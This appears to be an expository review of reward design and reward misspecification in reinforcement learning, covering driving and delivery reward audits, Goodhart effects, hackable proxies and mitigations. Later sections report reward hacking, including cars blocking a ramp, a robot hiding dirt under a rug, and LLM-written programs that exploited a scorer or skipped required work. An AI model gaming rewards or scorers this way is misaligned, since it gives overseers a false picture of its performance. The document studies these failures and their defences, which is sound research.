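At this value the van completes 10.5 trips for every crash. Those trips cover 105 km and the trip that ends in a crash adds 5 km, so the van crashes once every 110 km. Driving earns more reward than staying parked only if the van crashes less often than that.

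With the same bonus and any penalty $C$, the van breaks even if it completes $(C+5)/10$ trips per crash, driving $C + 10$ km in total. A penalty of 999,990 makes driving worthwhile only if the van crashes less than once per million kilometres. Raising the arrival bonus from 20 to 110 while keeping the penalty at 100 cuts the break-even distance from 110 km per crash to 15.5 km.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that a 10 km road has a probability $q$ of a crash halfway and an 11 km road has none. The average returns are $10 - 115q$ and 9, so the policy takes the longer road only if $q$ is above 1/115, or about 0.9 per cent. With the penalty of 999,990, that threshold falls to about one in a million.

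### An audit of 19 papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of calculation to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. They proposed eight checks for any reward:

1. Does it reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result?
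2. Does it rank two trips in a different order from the one people agree on?
3. Does it make driving worthwhile at a crash rate that people would not accept?
4. Do trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages?
5. Does it leave out something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort?
6. Do two of its terms measure the same outcome, as a crash penalty and a repair bill partly do?
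7. Did the designers adjust it until the agent behaved well?
8. Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode?

A yes to any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward. A yes to the others is a warning.

For the third check, Knox and colleagues use a principle from utility theory. Take a bad outcome A, a middling outcome B and a good outcome C, with returns $G_A$, $G_B$ and $G_C$. Some probability $p$ makes B exactly as good as a gamble that gives C with probability $p$ and A otherwise:

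$$G_B = p\,G_C + (1-p)\,G_A.$$

This $p$ is the indifference point. In their test, A is a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, B is staying parked and C is a completed trip. They convert $p$ into a distance per crash with the formula

$$\text{km per crash} = \Big(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\Big) \times \text{route length},$$

which gives 110 km for the van above.

They could calculate the three returns for nine of the ten papers, since a crash appeared impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows four of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

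| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival | Break-even km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | Driving always scores higher |
| City driving, CIRL (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | Driving always scores higher |
| Motorway driving (2019) | 0 | 674 | 1,358 | Driving always scores higher |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 602 | 1,225 | Driving always scores higher |
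| Turn at a junction (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd, LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 |

The audit's appendix prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but only −2,342 fits the paper's penalty formula and the audit's own result.

The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for the damage when a crash wrecks the car, so 0.02 mm of progress cancels out the damage penalty. CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian, but the car earns that much in 0.17 seconds at 60 km/h.

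The two rewards that passed the second check failed the third. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, makes driving worthwhile for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. This implies that the teenagers travel roughly 2,000 km per crash.

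These figures depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route when they couldn't find its length, and they treated the driving before the crash as nearly faultless. One of the seven failing rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The human figures also leave out bumps that nobody reported to the police, while a simulator may count every contact. But these details are too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

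Settings outside the reward formula can also change the exchange rate. The junction reward subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. The 0.11 km in the table assumes a time limit of 20 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds and everything else unchanged, staying put earns −3 instead of −1, and the break-even distance falls to 0.05 km per crash. Only one of the ten papers gave all the details needed for a calculation like this.

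Discounting weakens penalties further. Knox and colleagues added up rewards without discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training. At γ = 0.99 with ten steps per second, a crash penalty of 100 shrinks to 90 when the crash is one second away and to 0.24 when it is a minute away. The policy can still learn to brake, but the penalty barely affects which road it takes.

### How the rewards came to be like this

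Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, for instance by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping like this. The policy-invariance theorem requires the shaping to be separate from the true reward, and none of the eight separated them.

Only two of the ten papers used no shaping, and only those two ranked a crash below staying parked. Their rewards penalise time and give nothing for distance covered, so a car that crashes halfway has earned nothing to offset the crash penalty. Two papers are too few to establish a rule, but the arithmetic is a reason to prefer a step penalty to a reward for speed or progress.

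Rewarding the share of the route covered has another weakness. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the second service.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove well enough. This may explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed an agent driving in circles and adjusted the reward. But a penalty chosen this way reflects what worked for one algorithm in one simulator, and it may work differently after longer training or on other roads. Serena Booth, three of the audit's authors and others later examined these problems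 in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites.

### Agents that refuse to drive

One argument for low penalties is practical. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it soon learns to stay parked. That is its best option given how badly it drives, but a parked car collects no driving experience, so the policy never improves.

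The van example shows how narrow the range of workable penalties is. With the bonus of 20, driving is worthwhile only if the van covers more than $C + 10$ km per crash. For a beginner that crashes every 20 km, the penalty has to be below 10. Once the van covers 1,000 km per crash, the penalty only has to be below 990.

Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping that they keep separate from the true reward. They can also start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the final stage of training uses the reward people want.

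Knox and colleagues didn't test this schedule and leave demonstrating it to future work. One difficulty is that it needs a lot of driving, because a policy that crashes once per million kilometres gives the designer very few crashes to learn from, even in a fast simulator.

The schedule also requires a final value for the penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a van costs 50 cents per kilometre to run, one death weighs as much as about 23 million km of driving. Other terms, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, are harder to price.

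### Later reviews of driving rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar problems three years later in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest safety term, which they found in a dozen papers, is a fixed penalty for any collision. They point out that this penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. It also penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

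One remedy is LeTS-Drive's penalty, which is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ for a crash at $v$ metres per second. It subtracts about 2,300 from the reward at walking pace and 100,500 at 36 km/h. Even with the larger penalty, if the car crossed LeTS-Drive's 40-metre map at 36 km/h, driving would still be worthwhile with one crash about every 35 km.

Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend penalising near misses, for example when a car is only a few seconds from a collision at its current speed. They repeat the audit's warning that when a car waits at a blocked road, the penalty for lost time grows until it exceeds the crash penalty. In the junction reward above, that takes 200 seconds. They call for a standard way to validate rewards before training.

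*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another safety term, a small bonus for every time step without a collision. If a parked car receives it too, staying parked can earn more than arriving, despite the arrival bonus. Suppose the van's 10 km trip takes 20 minutes, the time limit is an hour and each minute without a collision earns 0.5. Arriving then earns 20, including 10 from the collision-free minutes, while staying parked for the full hour earns 30.

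### Late parcels and skipped customers

Delivery rewards set exchange rates in the same way. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 per kilometre and 0.1 per minute of lateness. Arriving 30 minutes late then lowers the reward by 3, the same as driving 3 km, so if arriving on time requires a 4 km detour, the best policy is to be late. At 0.2 per minute, the same delay lowers the reward by 6, and the best policy is to make the detour. Under either weight, one customer who waits an extra hour counts the same as 60 customers who each wait an extra minute.

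When each visit earns a bonus, the van loses that bonus for every customer it skips. If a visit earns 5 and serving a particular customer adds 6 km to the route, skipping that customer still raises the total reward by 1, provided the rules allow it. If the van must serve everyone, 20 customers always add 100 in bonuses, so without discounting the bonuses don't affect which route is best.

Jacobsen, Lischka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Dial-a-Ride*, measured how such weights affect a trained policy. In their problem, electric vehicles pick up passengers and take them to their destinations. The reward subtracts weighted amounts for energy, waiting and lateness, and adds a bonus for each request served. They trained policies with four sets of weights on problems with 100 requests and up to eight vehicles.

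| Weights for energy, waiting, lateness and service | Requests served | Vehicles used | Total energy | Average lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 6.1 | 43.4 kWh | 0 s |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | 100% | 6.2 | 48.0 kWh | 0 s |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 74% | 8.0 | 30.4 kWh | 0 s |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 100% | 5.6 | 46.6 kWh | 40 s |

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, so the third row amounts to cutting the service bonus to a tenth. The policy saved 13 kWh but left 26 of every 100 requests unserved, even though it used every vehicle. In the last row, waiting and lateness were penalized a tenth as much as in the first. The policy learned to make passengers share vehicles, so it used fewer vehicles but made people late.

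Jacobsen and colleagues used the last set of weights in their further experiments because they judged the delay acceptable for shared rides. In a larger test with 250 requests, their policy scored 9.5 per cent higher than a conventional search method. It served every request, with an average lateness of 30 seconds, while the conventional method served about 95 per cent and was never late. An operator who cared more about punctuality could reasonably prefer the conventional method.

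The bonuses and penalties in a published reward sometimes have very little effect. Majid, Sofi and Yousuf (2026), in *Context-Aware Error Mitigation Orchestration for Hybrid Quantum Reinforcement Learning on NISQ Systems*, train a delivery policy that runs on a simulated quantum circuit. Their reward adds 5 for each customer served and subtracts 100 for each one left out, so missing a customer counts as much as 105 extra units of distance. But their program keeps opening new routes until it has served everyone, so the penalty never applies.

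The bonuses would also add up to a constant if γ were 1, as it is in Majid and colleagues' statement of the problem. In training they use 0.99, so each trip back to the depot delays all the remaining bonuses by a step. With 50 customers still to serve, that delay lowers the total discounted reward by about 2 units, in addition to the penalty for the distance driven. The bonus therefore slightly discourages trips to the depot, an effect unrelated to its purpose of rewarding progress.

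The size of the map can also change the exchange rate. In *Quantum Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, Andrés (2026) divides every distance by the map's diagonal and gives a bonus of 1 per customer served. The bonus therefore offsets about 14 km of driving on a map 10 km square and 141 km on one 100 km square. The distance penalty for a single leg can't exceed the bonus, but the penalty for a trip out and back can.

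Andrés adds a bonus of 5 for serving nearby customers. Even when the van serves everyone, the total from this bonus depends on the order of the visits, unlike the total from the ordinary visit bonus. A plan that earns the nearby bonus one more time than another can be up to five map diagonals longer and still score at least as high, if their other reward terms are equal.

A designer can calculate the penalty from the customers left out instead of choosing a constant. *Vehicle-as-Prompt* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for fleets with a limited number of vehicles of different kinds. If a policy uses up its vehicles before visiting every customer, the program subtracts the cost of a separate round trip from the depot for each remaining customer, using the highest running cost and the highest fixed cost of any vehicle. Huang and colleagues argue that constant penalties can make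 training unstable, while theirs has a physical meaning. They tested removing five other parts of their method but not this penalty, so the evidence doesn't show how much it helps.

Their penalty is also an exchange rate, and it differs between customers. The penalty for leaving out a customer is the cost of sending one more vehicle there and back, although the fleet has none left to send. Suppose the highest running cost is 1 per kilometre and the highest fixed cost is 5. The penalty is then 45 for a customer 20 km from the depot, but only 7 for one who lives 1 km away. If fitting in the nearer customer would add 10 km to the other routes, at 1 per kilometre, the policy scores higher by leaving that customer out.

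## What stronger optimisation does to a proxy, 2022 to 2026

Suppose a delivery van can take three routes to a customer. The company counts the harm each route does to other people as extra kilometres, and wants the route with the lowest total.

| Route | Length | Harm | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on main roads | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C, through a side street | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| B, past a school | 8 | 5 | 13 |

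The van starts on route A, and the planner's reward is minus the route length. If the planner searches briefly and finds only C, the length falls by 1 km and the true cost by 0.5, so the reward seems to work. If it searches for longer with the same reward function, it finds B, which is another 1 km shorter but raises the true cost to 13, higher than A's.

The designers in the audit of driving rewards adjusted their rewards until the agent behaved well. Designers who do this test a reward only against the policies that their current methods can find. Using a larger network or training for longer may produce other policies.

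### Nine proxies and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies to see what happens as optimisation gets stronger. They used four simulated tasks: controlling a few self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a proxy and then scored it by a true reward not used in training.

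"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy contains the right quantities with the wrong weights. An ontological error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. An error of scope measures the right thing in only part of the area. Route length leaves out harm altogether, so it resembles the paper's pandemic proxy that ignored political cost, which the paper classes as an ontological error.

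Their main measure of strength was the size of the neural networks. Depending on the task, the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Weights | Yes | Yes |
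| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost too low | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too low | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
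| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, and longer training lowered it for a sixth. The sixth proxy, in Riverraid, put too little weight on smooth movement. Its true reward rose with the proxy and then fell as training continued, but network size had no such effect.

Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the traffic policy could control its cars, by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the pandemic task, they increased random testing to give the policy better information, which lowered the true reward only slightly.

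These figures don't show how often real rewards fail. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, and every test ran in simulation.

### The car on the ramp

The clearest case is the traffic example in which the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp. The proxy is average speed, while the true reward is mainly for short commutes. The policy controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The policy receives the positions and speeds of its own cars and their neighbours, and sets how hard its cars accelerate.

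Policies with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars a little. Only policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

Average speed, the proxy reward, can rise when a car stays on the ramp instead of merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 90 km/h. If it stays put, 20 drive at 100 km/h and one at 0, for an average of about 95 km/h. Over a 3 km stretch, the 20 motorway drivers save 12 seconds each, or four minutes in total. The ramp driver would have needed two minutes after merging, so total commuting time is higher once that driver's trip takes more than six minutes, but average speed stays at about 95 km/h however long the driver waits.

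Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Policies with networks below a certain size merged, while larger ones blocked the ramp and the true reward dropped sharply. Route choice can jump in the same way. If there is no road between C and B, the true cost goes from 9.5 to 13 in one step, and the move from A to C gives no sign of the jump.

They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a small trusted policy and raised an alarm if the two differed greatly. On the task with average speed as the proxy, the three detectors gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks.

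Stronger optimisation was sometimes harmless or helpful. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But a few policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues turned this kind of disagreement into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ has

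$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Let $J_1$ be minus the length of the van's route and $J_2$ minus its true cost. Switching from route A to route C raises $J_1$ from −10 to −9 and $J_2$ from −10 to −9.5. Switching from A to B raises $J_1$ to −8 but lowers $J_2$ to −13, so the pair is hackable. If the company closes route B to its vans, the two rewards are unhackable over the fixed routes that remain.

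An imperfect proxy can be safe when the van must pick one route from a fixed list. For example, a proxy might give routes A and C a reward of −10 and route B a reward of −13. This leaves out the small difference between A and C, but never ranks a worse route above a better one. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward has such a proxy, as long as the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently.

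Their main theorem covers policies that may choose at random, with any probabilities. For these policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one gives every policy the same score. The safe proxy above fails this test. A van that takes C on 90 per cent of trips and B on 10 per cent has an average true return of −9.85 and an average proxy return of −10.3. Switching to A every time raises the proxy return to −10 but lowers the true return to −10.

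The random mixtures of three routes correspond to the points of a triangle with a route at each corner. The average return changes at a constant rate across the triangle, so mixtures with equal returns lie on straight parallel lines. Unless the lines for the two rewards run in the same direction, some mixture will have a higher average return than another under one reward and a lower one under the other.

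The theorem still holds if the policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. It also covers the neural routing solvers during training, because they sample each next stop from a probability distribution.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. In the example, the switch to A counts even though it is worse by only 0.15 km. A hackable pair of rewards may also never lead to hacking, because training may not reach the policies on which the rewards disagree. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every policy, so a designer has to make the proxy safe by limiting which policies the optimiser can reach or how far it goes.

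### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* follows the first of these approaches. It assumes that a trusted base policy exists and that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated over the situations this policy encounters.

Suppose that out of 1,000 trips, the company's drivers take A 500 times, C 499 times and B once. The correlation between length and true cost is then 0.88, so the shorter route is usually better. If the drivers took all three routes equally often, the correlation would be −0.79, and length would not qualify as a proxy.

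The method subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy and maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})},$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each action in each state. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The theory sets $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy.

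For the van, λ is 0.23. After the penalty, always taking C scores −9.23, keeping the drivers' habits scores −9.50, and always taking B scores −15.4. A theorem also gives a lower limit on the change in true return, which is 0.16 for switching from the drivers' habits to always taking C. The actual improvement is 0.25.

The experiments reused three of the 2022 simulators. In the insulin task, the true reward now measured the patient's health and the proxy prioritised saving money. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs.

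| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The best penalty achieved 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task, and 21 per cent in the pandemic task.

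The kind of penalty also mattered. A simpler version compares only the choices that the two policies make in each state, not how often they reach that state. In the insulin task, policies trained with this version never beat the base policy. It can also penalise a large change in a van's route too little, because one unusual turn can put the van on streets that the drivers never use, even if it then drives down them exactly as they would.

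The table reports each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, so these results show the penalties at their best. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, and the formula for λ needs the correlation, which also depends on the true reward. The method also assumes that the base policy rarely does harm. If a quiet new road opened, the penalty would discourage the van from using it, just as it discourages route B.

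### Stopping before the fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for a point at which to stop optimising. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They tested small grids, trees and randomly generated problems, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger.

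Their explanation also treats policies as points in a space with straight edges, like the positions of a walker in a fenced field. In this example, the proxy is the distance walked north, and the true reward is the distance north plus the distance west. Walking north raises both equally until the walker reaches a fence that runs 2 km east for every 1 km north. Following the fence still raises the proxy by 1 for each kilometre north, but lowers the true reward by 1.

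The stopping rule uses the angle between the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest, here 45 degrees. The walker stops when the proxy rises by less per kilometre walked than the sine of that angle, which is 0.71. In the open field, the proxy rises by 1 per kilometre. Along the fence, the walker must walk 2.24 km to get 1 km further north, so the proxy rises by only 0.45 per kilometre and the walker stops.

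The rule would also stop a walker at a fence that runs 2 km west for every 1 km north, where carrying on would have raised the true reward by 3. It has to stop there because it uses only the size of the angle, which doesn't show whether the true reward lies to the east or the west. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem.

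Karwowski and colleagues assume that the designer knows an upper limit on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the rule may offer no protection. For the van's three routes, the angle is about 142 degrees, and the steepest improvement from A leads straight to B. Early stopping helps only when the optimiser passes through good policies before reaching bad ones, as did the planner that found C first.

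### Doubting the reward, and charging for known tricks

A designer can also tell the agent to trust some rewards less than others. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, keeps several estimates of each action's value and several ratings from simulated human judges. The agent picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

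where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ measures how much the estimates differ, $\sigma_h$ measures how much the judges differ, and the other letters are weights. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where the disagreement is greatest.

On a grid of 100 squares with three traps that gave a misleading reward, an ordinary learner entered the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with 274 times for Singha's learner. But the disagreement that the method needs was built into the test, because one of the simulated judges was designed to rate the traps erratically. Real judges might all overlook the same harm. In another comparison, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0.

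Singha proves that disagreement among the judges lowers the score only for positive values, so a length reward, which is negative, would need a different formula. Suppose route A has a return of −10 and a denominator of 1, while route B has a return of −8 and a denominator of 2 because the judges disagree about it. A then scores −10 and B scores −8/2 = −4, so the disagreement makes B look better. Adding 20 to every return before dividing would fix this example, giving A a score of 10 and B a score of 6.

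When the designer already knows how an agent might cheat, a direct penalty is simpler. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares. A sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty, so the robot could earn reward by covering dirt with a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, it finished with a proxy score of 23 and put no dirt in the bin. A second robot was penalised for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. It also scored 23, but put two of the four pieces in the bin.

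In this grid, the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts, so the penalty measures the proxy's error exactly. For the van, the equivalent would be knowing the harm on every street and adding it to the length, which gives exactly what the van should minimise. The second robot also had 800 training episodes instead of 500 and saw demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Osei used only one layout and makes no claim about others.

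### Programs that a language model writes

Similar failures occur when the optimiser is a language model that writes code. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*, and argue that large models trained on internet data can make such failures worse. They chose accounts they found interesting, so the collection can't show how common the failures are.

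In experiments on a task called CloudCast, a language model writes a program that plans how to copy data between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible. The plan sends data along network links that each have a price, much as a van's route follows roads of known length. A search system scores each program and asks the model to improve on earlier ones, usually the best.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tried 12 simple search systems on this task. Their best scores averaged 0.0098, compared with 0.0095 for three systems that were more elaborate. A score several times as high would arouse suspicion, but a program that gained only a few per cent by exploiting the scorer would be hard to spot.

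In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found such a program at the top of one system's results. The scorer used prices from the network data the program submitted instead of the official network, so it could price a plan at a fraction of its true cost. The plan still delivered its data, and running the program again gave the same false price. Only comparing the submitted network with the official one revealed the error. As with the robots that slid along walls, the fault was in how the scorer measured the path.

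The results compare search systems that improve earlier programs with a baseline that asks the model for each new program independently, at equal computing cost. One system's best CloudCast score was 1.08 times the baseline's before the exploit was removed and 1.05 times afterwards.

Another task, scheduling 300 database transactions, had a much larger error. One system scored 5.06 times the baseline with a program that scheduled only three of the transactions, much like a delivery route that is short because it skips 99 per cent of the customers. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all left out transactions, because the system kept building on programs that had scored well.

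*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second AI agent to stop such tricks from spreading. The agent reads each program that passes the scorer, and the system doesn't build on any program the agent flags as an exploit. This depends on the second agent's judgement, so a direct check that every transaction is in the schedule is safer where possible.

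### When length is the goal

These results don't show that strong optimisation is harmful in itself. In the same experiments, the scorers for two geometry puzzles checked that each answer was valid, and Oved and colleagues report no exploits on either. On one of the puzzles, the search systems beat the baseline by 23 to 28 per cent, their largest genuine advantage on any task.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also used a TSP benchmark, in which language models looked for the shortest tour of 100 cities and were scored by the length of the tour they found. As long as the scorer uses the given distances and checks that the tour visits every city once, a better score means a better tour. The neural solvers likewise came closer to the best known length when they built many tours and kept the shortest.

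In the van example, this means setting the harm to zero on every route. The true costs are then 10, 9 and 8, and the planner that finds B has found the best route. If a delivery company used the same planner in a town where B passes a school, the costs would again be 10, 9.5 and 13, and a planner that stopped at C would serve the company better.

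## Forbidding, pricing and repairing broken constraints, 2018 to 2026

A company that knows route B passes a school can delete B from the planner's choices, so that the shortest remaining route, C, is also the best. Neural routing solvers do something similar each time they add a stop, using a feasibility mask that sets the probability of every forbidden next stop to zero. Bello and colleagues' network masked places already on the tour. Since 2018 researchers have also used masks for vehicle capacity, where they work very well, and for delivery times, where they often fail. These failures led to three other approaches: penalizing violations, undoing bad choices while building the route, and repairing a finished route.

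### Why capacity is easy to enforce

Suppose a van has 3 crates left and the remaining customers have ordered 2, 5 and 6. The mask removes the customers who ordered 5 and 6, so the van can serve the third or return to the depot. If it serves that customer, it has 1 crate left and the other two stay masked. The van must then return to the depot and reload, which makes both available again.

The mask only has to check the next stop, because no permitted choice can make the route impossible to complete. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because the van can return to the depot at any step. Every order must also fit into an empty van, and the number of trips must be unlimited. With a fixed number of vans, a policy can load them so that the last order fits into none of them.

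### An allowed stop that leads to a dead end

A time window sets the earliest and latest times at which a customer may be served. A van that arrives early waits, and one that arrives late breaks the constraint. *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a depot (v0) and three customers.

| Stop | Opens at hour | Closes at hour |
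|---|---|---|
| v0 (depot) | 0 | 7 |
| v1 | 1 | 4 |
| v2 | 2 | 4 |
| v3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the drive from the depot to v1 takes one hour and every other drive takes two. The van leaves at hour 0 and reaches v1 at hour 1. It could reach either v2 or v3 at hour 3, while both are open, so a mask that checks only the next stop permits both. If the van goes to v2 first, it reaches v3 at hour 5 and the depot at hour 7, just in time. If it goes to v3 first, it can't reach v2 until hour 5, an hour after v2 closes.

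Returning to the depot doesn't help, because the van can reload crates there but not make up lost time. A second van would solve the problem by leaving the depot at hour 0 and going straight to v2. Bi and colleagues therefore consider the difficulty much less serious for fleets than for a single vehicle, whose task is the travelling salesman problem with time windows.

An exact mask would permit a stop only if at least one punctual way to finish the tour remained. Twenty remaining customers can be visited in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Clever methods don't need to try them all, but computing the exact mask is still NP-hard, like the TSP itself. Finding a punctual tour is NP-hard even when its length doesn't matter, and a program that could compute the exact mask quickly could also build such a tour quickly by taking any permitted stop at each step.

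### Charging for lateness

If a program can't forbid every bad choice, it can subtract something from the reward for each minute of lateness. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the model of states, actions and rewards. The policy must earn the highest average return it can while keeping the average cost within a limit κ. For a tour $\tau$ of length $L(\tau)$, the problem is

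$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[-L(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa, \qquad C(\tau) = \sum_i \max(t_i - u_i,\ 0),$$

where $t_i$ is the arrival time at stop $i$ and $u_i$ is its closing time. Bi and colleagues set κ to 0.

A limit on an average may seem too weak for a rule that no route may break. If κ is 5 minutes, a van can be on time for five trips and 30 minutes late on the sixth and still meet the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) tested, on a simulated car, a standard method that limits the average. The safety cost averaged 13.7 per episode but was at least 48 in the worst tenth of episodes. The paper's proposed method, which adds information about safety to the state, cut the average to 0.22 and had a cost of zero in at least 99 per cent of episodes.

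With κ = 0 the problem disappears. Lateness is never negative, so arriving early at one stop can't make up for arriving late at another. The average can be zero only if every route the policy might produce reaches every stop on time.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the length and the cost using a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ -\mathbb{E}\big[L(\tau) + \lambda\,(C(\tau) - \kappa)\big].$$

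For any fixed λ this is an ordinary reward with an exchange rate between minutes and kilometres. The difference is that the training program can also adjust λ. After each round it measures the average cost $\bar C$ and sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - \kappa)\big),$$

where η is a step size. Sharma and Lau (2025), in *Hybrid Learning and Optimization methods for solving Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, use an update of this kind, in which the new multiplier is the old one plus a step size times the violation.

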